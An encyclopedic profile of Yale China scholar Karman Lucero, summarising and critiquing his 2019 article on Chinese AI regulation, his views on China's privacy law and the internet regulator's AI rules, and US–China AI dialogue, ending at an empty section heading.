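# Karman Lucero: career and work on Chinese technology law and US–China AI governance

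## Who is Karman Lucero, and what led to the Yale fellowship?

Karman Lucero is an American lawyer who studies how China governs artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. He works at the Paul Tsai China Center, a research centre at Yale Law School for Chinese law and US–China relations. Yale Center Beijing listed him as a senior fellow of the Tsai Center for a talk in Beijing in May 2026. He writes on Chinese technology law and organises unofficial meetings where American and Chinese specialists discuss AI.

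China's rules on AI matter to people outside China partly because Beijing wrote binding ones early. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, counted Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and generative AI among the world's first binding national rules on AI. It argued that any country or company that wants to compete with, cooperate with or understand China's AI sector has to study them closely. Doing so requires the ability to read Chinese legal texts and knowledge of the institutions behind them. Lucero reads Mandarin, trained as a lawyer and worked on AI policy in the United States before he came to Yale. But he has published little: one long law journal article from 2019, one short essay from 2024, and a few interviews and comments to the press.

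### Education and early work

Lucero has a bachelor's degree in history from Columbia University, according to *Karman Lucero*, his author page at the law and national security site Lawfare. Before law school, he was a teaching fellow in Manghuai Township, in rural Yunnan in China's far southwest, with Teach for China, a non-profit that placed university graduates in rural schools. His fullest biography, DigiChina's *Karman Lucero*, is the source for this but doesn't cover what he taught or for how long. He speaks and reads Mandarin.

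He then returned to Columbia for a J.D. The law school named him a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, an honour for high grades, and he became editor-in-chief of the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law*, which later published his one long scholarly article.

Two other jobs appear only on *Karman Lucero*, the alumni page of his former employer Data & Society. He worked at the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the branch of the US Treasury that administers economic sanctions, and with the United Nations Assistance to the Khmer Rouge Trials, the UN's side of the Cambodian tribunal that tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge regime. The page gives no dates or duties for either job, so it is unclear where they fit in his career. They explain why Data & Society describes his background as one in public and international law, which his other biographies do not suggest.

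Lucero's documented work on AI begins at Microsoft, where he worked on AI law and policy, telecommunications policy and criminal justice reform in the US Government Affairs Office. He then moved to the Data & Society Research Institute, a New York non-profit that studies the social effects of data and automation. There he researched AI's effects on law and society for the Intelligence and Autonomy project. Both jobs came before Yale, and neither involved China, as his biographies describe them.

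None of the biographies gives dates for these posts or for his arrival at Yale. The order is reasonably certain, though, because DigiChina places Data & Society directly before the Center and Microsoft before Data & Society.

### The Paul Tsai China Center

Paul Gewirtz, a professor of constitutional law, founded Yale's China Center in 1999. He had earlier served in the Clinton administration, leading a programme of legal cooperation with China that the two countries' presidents, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin, launched at their October 1997 summit. Alumni gifts, grants and support from the Law School funded the Center for its first 17 years, Gewirtz told the Yale Daily News. In March 2016 Joseph Tsai, executive vice chairman of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, gave the Center $30 million. Yale renamed it after his father, Paul Tsai, the first student from Taiwan to earn the Law School's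 research doctorate.

China's technology rules apply to Alibaba, so a major donor to the Center has an interest in the field Lucero covers. That interest did not stop the Center from employing Lucero, whose 2019 article openly criticizes Beijing's approach to AI at the time.

The Center has always done more than research. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Paul Tsai China Center to collaborate with Brookings Institution* (2018) lists its purposes as helping to advance legal reform in China, improving US–China relations and increasing American understanding of China. Its staff and visitors have worked with Chinese experts on administrative law, criminal law and the courts, and the Center has helped to arrange exchanges between senior figures from both countries. The 2018 partnership with Brookings, a Washington think tank, was meant to give the Center a larger presence in the capital. The plans included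 joint working groups, "track two" talks between academics, companies and others outside government, and "track 1.5" talks, which officials also join without formally negotiating. An institution with these aims naturally attracts people who value talking to Chinese counterparts, and Lucero later argued for such dialogue himself.

His colleagues' projects give an idea of the day-to-day work. Jeremy Daum, also a senior fellow, founded China Law Translate, a website with open-source English translations and analysis of Chinese laws. When The Wire China published *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* in 2025, he had been contributing to the site for more than a decade. He mainly researches criminal procedure, especially the treatment of juveniles and mentally ill people, and is an authority on China's "social credit" system. He also co-wrote a book for Chinese readers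 on US death penalty jurisprudence. Another senior fellow, Su Lin Han, grew up in Beijing, practised corporate law in Washington and Hong Kong, and advised the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank on legal and financial reform in China. Her work at the Center includes women's rights, according to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

Lucero covers technology. Yale Center Beijing lists his subjects as China's governance of emerging technologies, AI governance in the United States and worldwide, and relations between the two countries. He also named "how China engages in information control within its borders" when introducing himself in an undated transcript on archive.tw's *Karman Lucero* page.

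Much of Lucero's job is convening people. He has led several track-two dialogues on AI, in both military and civilian settings, with participants from the United States, China and other countries, according to CSCC's *AI Governance*, the notice for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China. He spent the summer of 2024 as a visiting scholar at Peking University Law School and has held a similar post at Renmin University, also in Beijing. He has spoken at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and at a rule-of-law forum of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to the same notice, he has also advised "various government agencies and international organizations", which it does not name. It is hard to judge from outside how much influence this advice has had.

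His title has changed over the years. Undated biographies at DigiChina and Lawfare list him as a fellow. Project Syndicate's *Karman Lucero*, the author page for his 2024 essay, lists him as an "associate research scholar and fellow". By October 2025, when Fudan University in Shanghai published an interview with him, he was an associate research scholar and senior fellow, and he was still a senior fellow in May 2026.

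The May 2026 talk was the first in a Yale Center Beijing series comparing American and Chinese legal approaches to AI. Lucero spoke alongside Han Wu, a partner at the Chinese law firm King & Wood. They planned to discuss real disputes over what goes into AI systems, such as copyrighted work and personal data, and what comes out, such as deepfakes and misinformation. For each dispute, they would explain how the country where it arose had dealt with it, then ask how the other country's law might have treated the same facts. Yale Center Beijing announced that Daum would give a similar talk eight days later on who is liable for harm involving AI systems.

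### Recent interests

The Fudan interview, Xiao (2025), in *Global Perspectives*, is the best guide to what has occupied Lucero lately. Fudan researchers interviewed specialists from more than ten countries for a report on trends in global AI governance. The Chinese text, Xiao (2025), in *国际观点荟萃*, includes his Chinese name, 陆凯 (Lu Kai). The interview came out in October, but in it he refers to an American policy "expected" in July, so he must have spoken some months earlier.

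Lucero splits AI governance into two parts. The first is who can get the chips, computing power, talent and data needed to develop AI, and the second is how companies and countries use it. He considers the first arguably the most critical problem for nearly every country except the United States and China, because most lack the data centres, energy supply and trained people. He thinks private companies looking for new markets are doing most of the building, and governments comparatively little, though he gives no figures for this in the short interview.

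Lucero does not recommend one approach to regulation for every case. He told Xiao that binding law can encourage investment by making the rules clear and stable, while looser standards may suit a technology at an early stage. He also has mixed views on "data sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own data and computing infrastructure. He finds it understandable that governments want AI systems that work in their own languages and reflect their own values, and that they fear a foreign power could switch those systems off. But he expects such demands to fragment the world further and weaken international institutions.

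In March 2025 the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times also published an interview with Lucero, *AI devt in China, the US should be two galaxies* (Wang, 2025), prompted by the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Lucero praised DeepSeek for publishing papers that explained how it had achieved more with less computing, since developers anywhere could use the methods. He urged governments not to treat open-source AI purely as a matter of national security. Asked what drives Chinese innovation, he named academic debate, talent, state investment and a regulatory balance that "for now" left room for smaller companies. He had recently attended the AI summit in Paris, where he said those calling for attention to risk and those calling for less regulation were "talking past each other".

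### DigiChina and the published work

DigiChina, which has the fullest biography of Lucero, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Stanford University hosts the project, which the Washington think tank New America previously published. Its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, described it in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* as a network of people from different institutions. They began by translating new Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data into English and explaining the context. Webster said translation has since become a little less important, and longer reports now make up more of the work.

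Both kinds of work appear in the project's newsletter. In April 2023 DigiChina published a translation of China's draft rules on generative AI, which regulators had circulated for comment. That August it gathered specialists to analyse a Chinese expert proposal for a general AI law, and in October 2024 it published an essay on China's overhauled rules for sending data abroad. DigiChina's work is often the most practical way for American lawyers and officials who do not read Chinese to understand such documents.

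Lucero is a listed contributor at DigiChina and at Lawfare, and New America's *Karman Lucero* is a further author page with the same biography as DigiChina's. Two publications have firm titles and dates:

- Lucero (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future*, filled 78 pages of the *Columbia Journal of Asian Law*. He argued there that China's AI ambitions had so far served rhetorical and political goals more than substantive ones.
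- Lucero, in *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, wrote for the opinion site Project Syndicate on 9 August 2024. The essay is about the limits of official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, and the greater promise of unofficial ones.

Journalists have also quoted him on Chinese privacy law and surveillance.

### The Party, the state and the internet regulator

Lucero's writing assumes some knowledge of how China makes rules. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws. Ministries and agencies under the State Council, the cabinet, write detailed regulations. The Chinese Communist Party stands above all of these bodies. Its leaders decide the direction of policy, and state bodies turn it into law and enforce it.

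The most important agency here is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has led the binding rules on algorithms and AI-generated content. It is both a state and a Party body, as it also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace under Xi Jinping, China's leader. Its remit keeps growing with the technology. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and the University of Cologne described them as the first national regulation anywhere devoted to such services. The rules address several risks, including users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

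According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China's top leaders began to pay close attention to AI in 2017. Since then, policy has alternated between control and growth, depending on how strong China believed its technology and economy to be. In July 2017, the State Council published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Lucero started from that plan in his 2019 article.

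## What did his 2019 article argue about China's plans to govern AI?

In the 2017 plan, China's leaders promised to lead the world in regulating AI as well as in building it. Lucero argued in his 2019 article that they were mainly asserting their authority to control AI and define the term. He thought this would strengthen the central government at first, but could later damage the institutions through which it governs. By "AI governance" he meant both policies to control and encourage the technology and the government's own use of it, for example in policing and the courts.

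### Why the word "AI" causes legal trouble

Lucero declines to define AI. He collects definitions from computer scientists, consultants and online encyclopaedias, and finds that they disagree. This matters because laws usually work by prohibiting something specific, such as murder. Lucero suspects that a law requiring AI to be "ethical" would mean about as little as a law requiring people to be good. Without a clear boundary, such a law could apply to almost any activity that uses software, or fail to settle actual disputes.

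He also draws on two American legal scholars' work on metaphor. Ryan Calo argued that lawyers understand new technologies through metaphors, and that every metaphor is already an argument. Michael Froomkin, writing about encryption in 1995, argued that a metaphor controls how people later think about its subject.

Lucero gives the example of a self-driving car that causes a crash. The law can blame only people, not the car. The driving system counts as the manufacturer's property or agent if the manufacturer is liable, and as the owner's tool if the owner is liable. Calling the system "AI" does not help a judge decide which of them is liable, and Lucero thinks the label can hide the question of who was responsible.

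The example is convincing about labels, but it doesn't show that a law on AI must have unlimited scope. A legislature can define the term and set a liability rule in the statute, as it does with other vague terms. Lucero concedes that courts have to interpret even a well-defined crime like murder. His objection is strongest against laws and plans that cover "AI" in general without specifying which systems or uses.

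### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is a document of that general kind. The English text is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and one of its four translators, Graham Webster, was then at the Paul Tsai China Center. The State Council set targets for the size of the industry and for the development of the law:

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and rules |
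|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

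Lucero complains that the line between the "core" industry and "related" industries is unclear, and that the plan has few concrete details on how China would govern AI. He compares the plan to a wish list for Santa, a comparison he takes from the translators' own analysis, DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017).

Lucero's criticism is only partly fair. In a later part of the plan, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing who is accountable, technical standards, and supervision of AI from design to use. It wanted tougher penalties for abusing data and violating privacy. It also told officials to speed up safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, which is close to what Lucero recommends at the end of his article. But he is right that the mechanisms are missing. A company could not tell from the plan when it would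 be liable or which agency would decide.

The industry targets are also a poor test of whether the plan worked, because the industry might have grown without it. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

According to Lucero, the plan had two audiences. The message to foreigners was that China would lead in AI and therefore in the world. He considers this message a great success because officials and executives abroad began to describe China's rise in AI with awe and alarm. The message to the Chinese public, companies and bureaucracy was that AI would bring growth and help the state foresee social problems, and that the central government would remain in charge of whatever changed.

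It is also easy to declare victory in the AI race because there is no agreed definition of winning. The investor Kai-Fu Lee divided AI into four kinds of application and judged China to be ahead, or about to be, in three. Jeffrey Ding, in a 2018 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, scored countries on hardware, data, research and commercial strength, and gave the United States 33 points and China 17. Lucero doesn't say who was right, but he takes the disagreement to show that whoever defines AI can also choose the winner.

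### Plans, agencies and standards

Chinese officials wrote many more plans after July 2017. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing counted at least 845 provincial AI policy documents. Lucero looked at a sample of provincial and city plans and found that many simply repeated the State Council's language. Hebei province wanted core AI industries worth 100 billion yuan by 2020, two thirds of the target for the whole country. Lucero quotes Ding's explanation that local leaders probably faced no penalty for missing such a target but might be promoted for hitting it. Some follow-up plans were more exact. The industry ministry's plan for the years to 2020 included concrete metrics, according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

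In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an office with 15 member organisations to carry out the State Council's plan. Lucero describes all 15 as responsible for regulating AI, which is an overstatement. The transport and industry ministries do write rules, but the list also includes two national academies, a fund for scientific research and two departments of the Central Military Commission. It leaves out the CAC, which later led work on the binding rules. The list is therefore better evidence of how many bodies the leadership wanted working on AI than of who would regulate it.

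China had no national AI law in 2019, and the legislature had listed the subject among those needing more study. Most rules that mentioned AI were technical standards. These are not formally binding, but officials consult them when reviewing and approving products, so companies have good reason to comply. China was also trying to shape international standards. In April 2018 an international committee on AI standards held its first meeting in Beijing, with a director from the Chinese company Huawei as chair.

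Lucero infers from this that Beijing wanted a monopoly over the legitimate use, definition and description of AI. Others could develop it, but the central government would decide whether they were doing so correctly. He acknowledges that China had not yet achieved this, and some of his own evidence counts against his inference. Chinese standards borrowed heavily from international ones. In a 2019 report, the national AI standards group advised companies to create ethics committees and questioned whether automating a decision always improves it. Lucero praises the report, but doubts that such a committee could discuss the government's use of AI in Xinjiang, the region where it was detaining Uyghurs on a mass scale.

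Lucero infers that the motive was monopoly from plans, appointments and standards that are all on record. These would look much the same if thousands of officials had just copied a priority set by their superiors.

### Strategic ambiguity

If a rule is vague, the central government can decide afterwards what it required, punish people who guessed wrong, and later change its interpretation. Lucero calls this "strategic ambiguity". Companies and local officials don't know exactly what counts as compliance, so they do more than the text requires. Foreign companies have to stay on good terms with the officials who can tell them what a rule means.

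His best example is a national standard on personal information that took effect in May 2018. The text called for explicit consent before a company collected sensitive data, but Hong Yanqing, one of the main drafters, said implied consent was enough. The Cybersecurity Law, which gave the standard its force, did not define consent. A company could follow the drafter's explanation and still break the rule as written. Lucero found a similar problem in the e-commerce law, which required companies both to delete users' data and to keep it for government investigators.

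These contradictions are the best-documented part of the argument, but it is less certain that anyone planned them. Lucero asks whether vague principles cause agencies to compete, or whether agencies that already compete can only agree on vague principles, and he leaves the question open. If the second explanation is right, the ambiguity began as a compromise rather than a strategy, though it may still be useful to Beijing.

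The government's own use of AI could add to central power more directly. Chinese rulers have long struggled to make distant local officials carry out orders, and Lucero quotes an old saying that the mountains are tall and the emperor is far away. Software that gathers information straight from the public lets the central government bypass those officials. One such tool he lists is predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. But he doesn't explain how any Chinese system makes its forecasts or whether they are accurate, so the example shows what the government hoped to do but gives little evidence of the results.

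### Institutional decay

Lucero then argues that the same ambiguity could become "chaotic" by confusing the officials on whom the centre depends. This would lead to what he calls institutional decay, in which "growing complexity, ambiguity, and transaction costs" make it harder for institutions to gather and share information and to divide up tasks. Transaction costs here are the time and effort people and agencies spend dealing with one another.

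One cause is bad information. Chinese officials already adjusted data to please their superiors, and a vague order to succeed at AI gave them more room to do so. Kai-Fu Lee had argued that ambitious plans would work for AI as they had for high-speed rail. Lucero replies that "developing AI" has no clear end point, unlike a railway, which is complete when the trains run. He notes that the Tsinghua researchers judged the success of AI policy almost entirely by how much officials were talking about it.

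Officials' fear of punishment also makes AI harder to govern. By 2018 an anti-corruption campaign had investigated 2.7 million officials and punished more than 1.5 million. Many responded by doing as little as possible, and the leadership then began to treat inaction as a kind of corruption too. An official who has to make a success of AI, without knowing what that means, could be punished for acting or for failing to act. Overlapping powers add to the difficulty. If a hacker crashes a self-driving car, the agencies for transport, cybersecurity, public safety and national security can all claim the case.

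Lucero also thought AI could weaken the institutions that used it. The Supreme People's Court was considering software that would compare judges' decisions with similar cases and warn of "abnormal judgments". He feared that judges would learn to match the software instead of applying the law to the case before them. Another system, Zero Trust, searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption among officials. A researcher on the project said it was good at finding corrupt officials but not at explaining how it had identified them. Officials who can't tell what will trigger an accusation may become even more cautious.

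Both fears are reasonable. But the court tool was still a proposal, and Lucero had no data on whether either tool had changed anyone's behaviour. He also didn't weigh the possible benefit of more consistent judgments against the harm to judges' independence of mind.

Lucero compares China's AI plans to the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to overtake other countries in farming and industry. In 1958 officials recorded a grain harvest of 375 million tons, which economists later put at about 215 million. A terrible famine followed. Lucero seriously doubts that AI policy will lead to famine, and his comparison is about the false reporting. He thinks success in AI is even easier to fake than a harvest, and writes that "hype is unlikely to succeed as a governance strategy."

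This part of the article gives evidence that Chinese institutions were under strain, but not that AI policy was straining them. Lucero treats the growth in street protests, from 10,000 in 1994 to 120,000 in 2008, as a possible sign that courts were failing people, but the 2017 plan came nine years after the later figure. The anti-corruption campaign also had other causes. The claim that AI would make things worse is a prediction, and Lucero mostly words it as one, with "might" and "could".

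### Regulating uses instead of "AI"

Lucero recommends that governments regulate particular uses of AI through institutions that already have expertise in the field. A transport ministry could write safety and liability rules for self-driving cars, and an education ministry could protect students' privacy when they use automated tutors. Such rules need not mention AI. He cites the US states of Indiana, whose legal definition of an insurance score covers algorithms, and Maine, which requires investigators of fraud in human services to disclose any algorithm they use in an audit.

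Lucero argued that well-drafted rules would not be enough. Agencies also needed the ability to enforce them, and he wanted people outside government to be able to challenge harmful uses, in court if necessary. He knew of no civil case in China over the unfair use of an algorithm. He urged Beijing to make companies and civil society groups feel safe discussing the harms. He was rather generous to the United States in his comparison, though. One of his examples, a New York City task force on automated decisions, could only make recommendations. Another, a California bill, dealt with the employment status of gig workers, not with algorithms as such.

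China has since moved some way towards regulating AI by use, with separate rules for services such as recommendation algorithms and AI companions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe a similar pattern in self-driving vehicles and finance, where local pilot projects feed into national standards. These pilots are evidence against Lucero's worry that local officials had become too frightened to experiment.

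Zhang (2024), a specialist in Chinese law, warns that China's lenient regulation of its AI companies could leave the rules lagging behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters. Lucero had already noted that regulators might overlook safety problems in self-driving cars to avoid slowing the technology down, but he blames political pressure and unclear responsibilities. If he is right, a stricter law would not help much unless officials also felt able to enforce it.

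### Vague plans in other countries

Lucero notes that at least 26 countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, had published AI plans, and that such plans tended to be vague about governance. Later research by Bareis and Katzenbach supports him. *Talking AI into Being* (2021) compared official strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as an unstoppable upheaval, stressed competition with other countries, and then presented their own leadership as the answer. Their earlier comparison, published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, found that national strategies often combined "grandiose ambitions" with little detail on how to achieve them.

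Bareis and Katzenbach found that the four governments wanted different things from AI. China emphasised social order and monitoring, while the Trump administration emphasised free markets and American workers. France presented AI as a humanist project, and Germany concentrated on manufacturing and ethics.

So we can learn little about China in particular from the vagueness of the 2017 plan. Lucero's case depends on who fills in the gaps afterwards. In the United States he saw courts, states, companies and campaigners doing so, sometimes against the federal government's wishes, whereas in China the Party can overrule all of them. The distinction is sound, but it would apply equally to a vague plan for any other technology.

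## What does he say about privacy, surveillance and information control in China?

China's legislature passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), on 20 August 2021. Lucero said in The Wall Street Journal that the law could help the central government control how lower-level agencies use and share data. But he saw nothing "resembling legal limits on government surveillance", and said Chinese civil society "still has very limited means of 'watching the watchmen'". The full article is available from Fox Business as *China passes one of the world’s strictest data-privacy laws*.

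The legislature had not released the final text when it announced the vote, and the Journal relied on the latest draft for several provisions. Lucero may have been judging a draft too. Creemers and Webster (2021) translated the final version for DigiChina in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, so readers can check his comment against the law.

### What companies must do

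Article 6 allows a company to collect only "the smallest scope" of personal information that its purpose requires. Article 13 requires a legal ground for using it, either the person's consent or one of six alternatives, such as fulfilling a contract or responding to a public health emergency. Article 14 requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, which settles, at least on paper, the confusion over implied consent that Lucero complained about in 2019.

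Article 24 requires companies to make automated decisions transparent and fair, and bars them from using these decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices. People can refuse personalised marketing. If an automated decision has a major influence on their rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and refuse to let software alone decide. Article 58 requires large platforms to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders and to publish regular reports on how they protect personal information.

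Under Article 66, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue for serious violations. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

Alexa Lee of the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, told the Journal that companies already complying with Europe's privacy law would have little trouble with China's, except for its national security provisions. Article 42 lets the internet regulator, the CAC, blacklist foreign organisations whose use of Chinese citizens' data harms national security or the public interest. Lee said companies could neither predict nor control how officials would use this power, which is a good example of what Lucero called strategic ambiguity.

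### What state bodies must do

Article 33 also applies the law to state bodies. Under Article 34, they must follow "the powers and procedures provided in laws or administrative regulations" and may not go beyond what their duties require. Article 26 allows cameras and facial recognition in public places only where public security requires them, and the operator must put up clear signs. These are legal limits, so Lucero's comment is too sweeping if taken literally.

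But the limits have wide exceptions. A state body does not need consent to use personal data for its statutory duties. Article 35 also excuses it from telling people that it is using their data if this would "impede" those duties, and Article 45 then removes their right to see or copy the data. Police can therefore use data secretly if they think that notice would hinder an investigation. Many countries allow such secrecy, but the PIPL does not require a judge or any other independent body to approve the decision. The rule on cameras also does little to restrain the police, because public security is their job. It does more to stop a shopping centre from using its footage for marketing. Linklaters, an international law firm, lists a further exception for government statistics and archives, where other laws take priority.

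Enforcement also differs for state bodies. If one breaks the law, Article 68 requires its superiors or the data protection authorities to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. The fines in Article 66 are aimed at businesses, since the larger fines depend on revenue. A city bureau that oversteps its powers therefore answers mainly to officials above it. It also cannot give itself new powers through a local rule, because Article 34 refers to national laws and to administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. These limits support the other half of Lucero's comment, that the centre could use the law to control lower-level agencies.

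He was also largely right about civil society. Individuals can sue if a data handler rejects a request to exercise their rights, and Article 69 makes the handler pay for harm unless it can prove that it was not at fault. But when a violation affects many people, Article 70 lets prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations designated by the CAC sue on their behalf. An independent campaign group cannot bring such a case unless the authorities designate it.

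The CAC polices online speech, oversees enforcement of the privacy law, and coordinates data protection work across the government, including special rules for facial recognition and AI. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the CAC, under its Party name, as one of the law's two principal drafters. Lucero's comment holds up well as a claim about limits that someone outside the state could enforce.

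### The meeting in Taiwan

Lucero told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that Chinese information control was one of his research subjects when they met in Taiwan on 13 March 2024 (archive.tw, *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, 2024). He was travelling with students and staff from Yale's International Security Studies programme, most of whom had come straight from Beijing, where they had discussed AI and cybersecurity with Renmin University students.

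Taiwan had held a presidential election two months earlier, and the visitors wanted to know how it had dealt with disinformation from China. According to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Conversation with Yale University delegation*, Tang thought ministers should not rule on whether a story was true. Volunteers ran a public fact-checking database instead. The government concentrated on "prebunking", which means warning people about a manipulative tactic or narrative before they encounter it.

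Lucero called Taiwan "a pioneer in a lot of these approaches". He asked Tang what role a government should have in matters of truth and free speech, since official debunking seemed to increase distrust. He also asked how the United States could rebuild a "fabric of trust" that he felt might no longer exist. Tang suggested starting with institutions that people of all parties regard as neutral, such as public libraries or the national standards institute, and giving people small, practical ways to take part in decisions.

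The questions suggest that Lucero is interested in how open societies handle false information as well as in how China censors. He did not describe any findings of his own about China. When a student asked how AI might affect Chinese society, Tang replied that someone could put the entire output of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, into an AI model on a USB stick and carry it past China's internet controls. Tang doubted that this would cause an uprising, but the possibility helps to explain why Chinese regulators treat chatbots as an information problem.

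### Who wrote China's AI rules?

Five months later, in his Project Syndicate essay, Lucero wrote that the CAC had issued "the only hard national-level regulations on AI (so far)". He argued that they focused mainly on controlling content, not on managing specific risks. Chatbots had to follow "socialist values" and the Party's position on sensitive topics, and he noted that the CAC had released its own chatbot based on Xi Jinping's political thought. He acknowledged that China also regulated many uses of AI sector by sector and had increasingly expert regulators, but he still described the system as vague and subject to changes in the political narrative.

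China had three main sets of binding AI rules at the time. The description of the first two below comes from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), and the dates and agencies come from Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Rules on | In force | Agencies that issued them with the CAC | Content control | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
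| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Industry and public security ministries, market regulator | Promote "mainstream value orientations"; adjust lists of hot topics by hand | Limits on price discrimination; protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets; a right to switch recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered text, sound, images and video) | January 2023 | Industry and public security ministries | Follow "the correct political direction"; no fake news | Labels on content that might mislead; real-name registration; prompts to get consent from people whose personal information is edited |
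| Generative AI | August 2023 | Six bodies, including the state planning commission and the education and science ministries | Uphold "core socialist values" | Duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethics |

The CAC took part in all three but did not issue any of the final rules alone. Lucero correctly identifies the agency that led the work but leaves out the other agencies.

His claims about content control are well supported. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes information control as "a core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance. Under the generative AI rules, providers have to prevent output that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines social stability. In practice, they also have to keep politically sensitive material out of their training data. Such controls are hard to automate completely, partly because Chinese internet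 users often write in slang and coded language that only someone who knows the culture well can understand. The Carnegie Endowment reported in March 2026 that AI tools scan and flag material, and human censors then decide the ambiguous cases.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with his claim. A delivery rider whom an algorithm pushes to work dangerously fast faces a specific, concrete risk, as does a customer who pays more because of a profile.

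Article 24 of the PIPL is a binding national rule on automated decisions, passed by the legislature. Lucero can leave it out of his count because it does not regulate "AI" by name, and Sheehan excludes the PIPL from his list for a similar reason. But Lucero argued in 2019 that the best rules for AI need not mention AI at all, and by that standard Article 24 should count.

### Two other readings

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules. He traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, which later became famous for TikTok. The apps used algorithms to choose what each user saw, and the Party feared losing its power to set the public agenda. Other concerns came later. For example, after academics and journalists documented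 the exploitative conditions of food delivery workers, officials added protections for those workers.

Sheehan's history supports Lucero's account of why the rules began, but also shows that their purpose widened as more people became involved. Sheehan also thinks the rules have made regulators more capable. Developers of algorithms that can influence public opinion must file information about their training data and how they use the system, and must assess its security themselves. The CAC built the registry for these filings to cover recommendation algorithms, then reused it for deep synthesis and generative AI. This is evidence against Lucero's 2019 fear of institutional decay, because officials were gathering better information and learning from each set of rules.

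Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the generative AI rules are far more lenient than they look. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan thought might be impossible for a chatbot. The final version, three months later, was much less restrictive. Zhang thinks it gives the public little protection and mainly signals to companies and officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. The economy was also weak in 2023, and American export controls were making advanced chips harder to get.

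This leniency does not extend to politics, though. Zhang says China regulated AI early mainly because it feared losing control over public discourse. Services that can shape public opinion need a security assessment before they launch, and she considers this a licensing requirement that no other country had. By February 2023, the authorities had also told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT.

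Zhang's reading therefore weakens Lucero's description of the CAC's rules as "stringent" but supports his view of their priorities. If the generative AI rules are strict about political content and loose about most other harms, their main purpose is to control content. Lucero's view fits these rules better than the rules on recommendation algorithms, which officials wrote during the crackdown on technology companies. The difference is consistent with the swings between control and growth that Singer and Sheehan found in Chinese AI policy.

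### Developments since 2024

Sheehan expected China to pass a general AI law after its targeted rules. It had not done so by early 2026, when Lawfare described "a dense web of administrative rules and platform-level obligations" in place of a single law like the European Union's AI Act. The legislature instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring. It is closer to a policy statement than to a rule that a company could break. Of the recent changes, this best fits the strategic ambiguity that Lucero described in 2019.

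Other recent rules are closer to what he recommended. In 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued detailed requirements for labelling AI-generated content. The April 2026 measures on AI companions likewise cover one type of product and specific harms. But Lucero had wanted agencies with expertise in each field to write such rules, and the CAC, the internet regulator, still led the work on both. Its experience is in online content, and Sheehan predicted that its lead might weaken as regulation moved on to other subjects. The companion rules suggest that this has been slow to happen.

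Central control is also looser in practice than Lucero's 2019 account implied. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) finds that Chinese local governments have played a "pivotal role" in carrying out and experimenting with AI policies, although authority remains more centralised than in the United States.

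## What does he think US–China talks on AI can achieve?

Lucero thinks the United States and China can agree on particular uses of AI but will not sign one treaty covering all of it. He argued this in an August 2024 essay, "Managing the Sino-American AI Race". The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May. He thought the meeting made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near, because AI was too broad a subject and the two sides wanted different things from the talks. He proposed "multiple, targeted bargains" instead, and expected unofficial experts to do most of the work on them.

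### The American side

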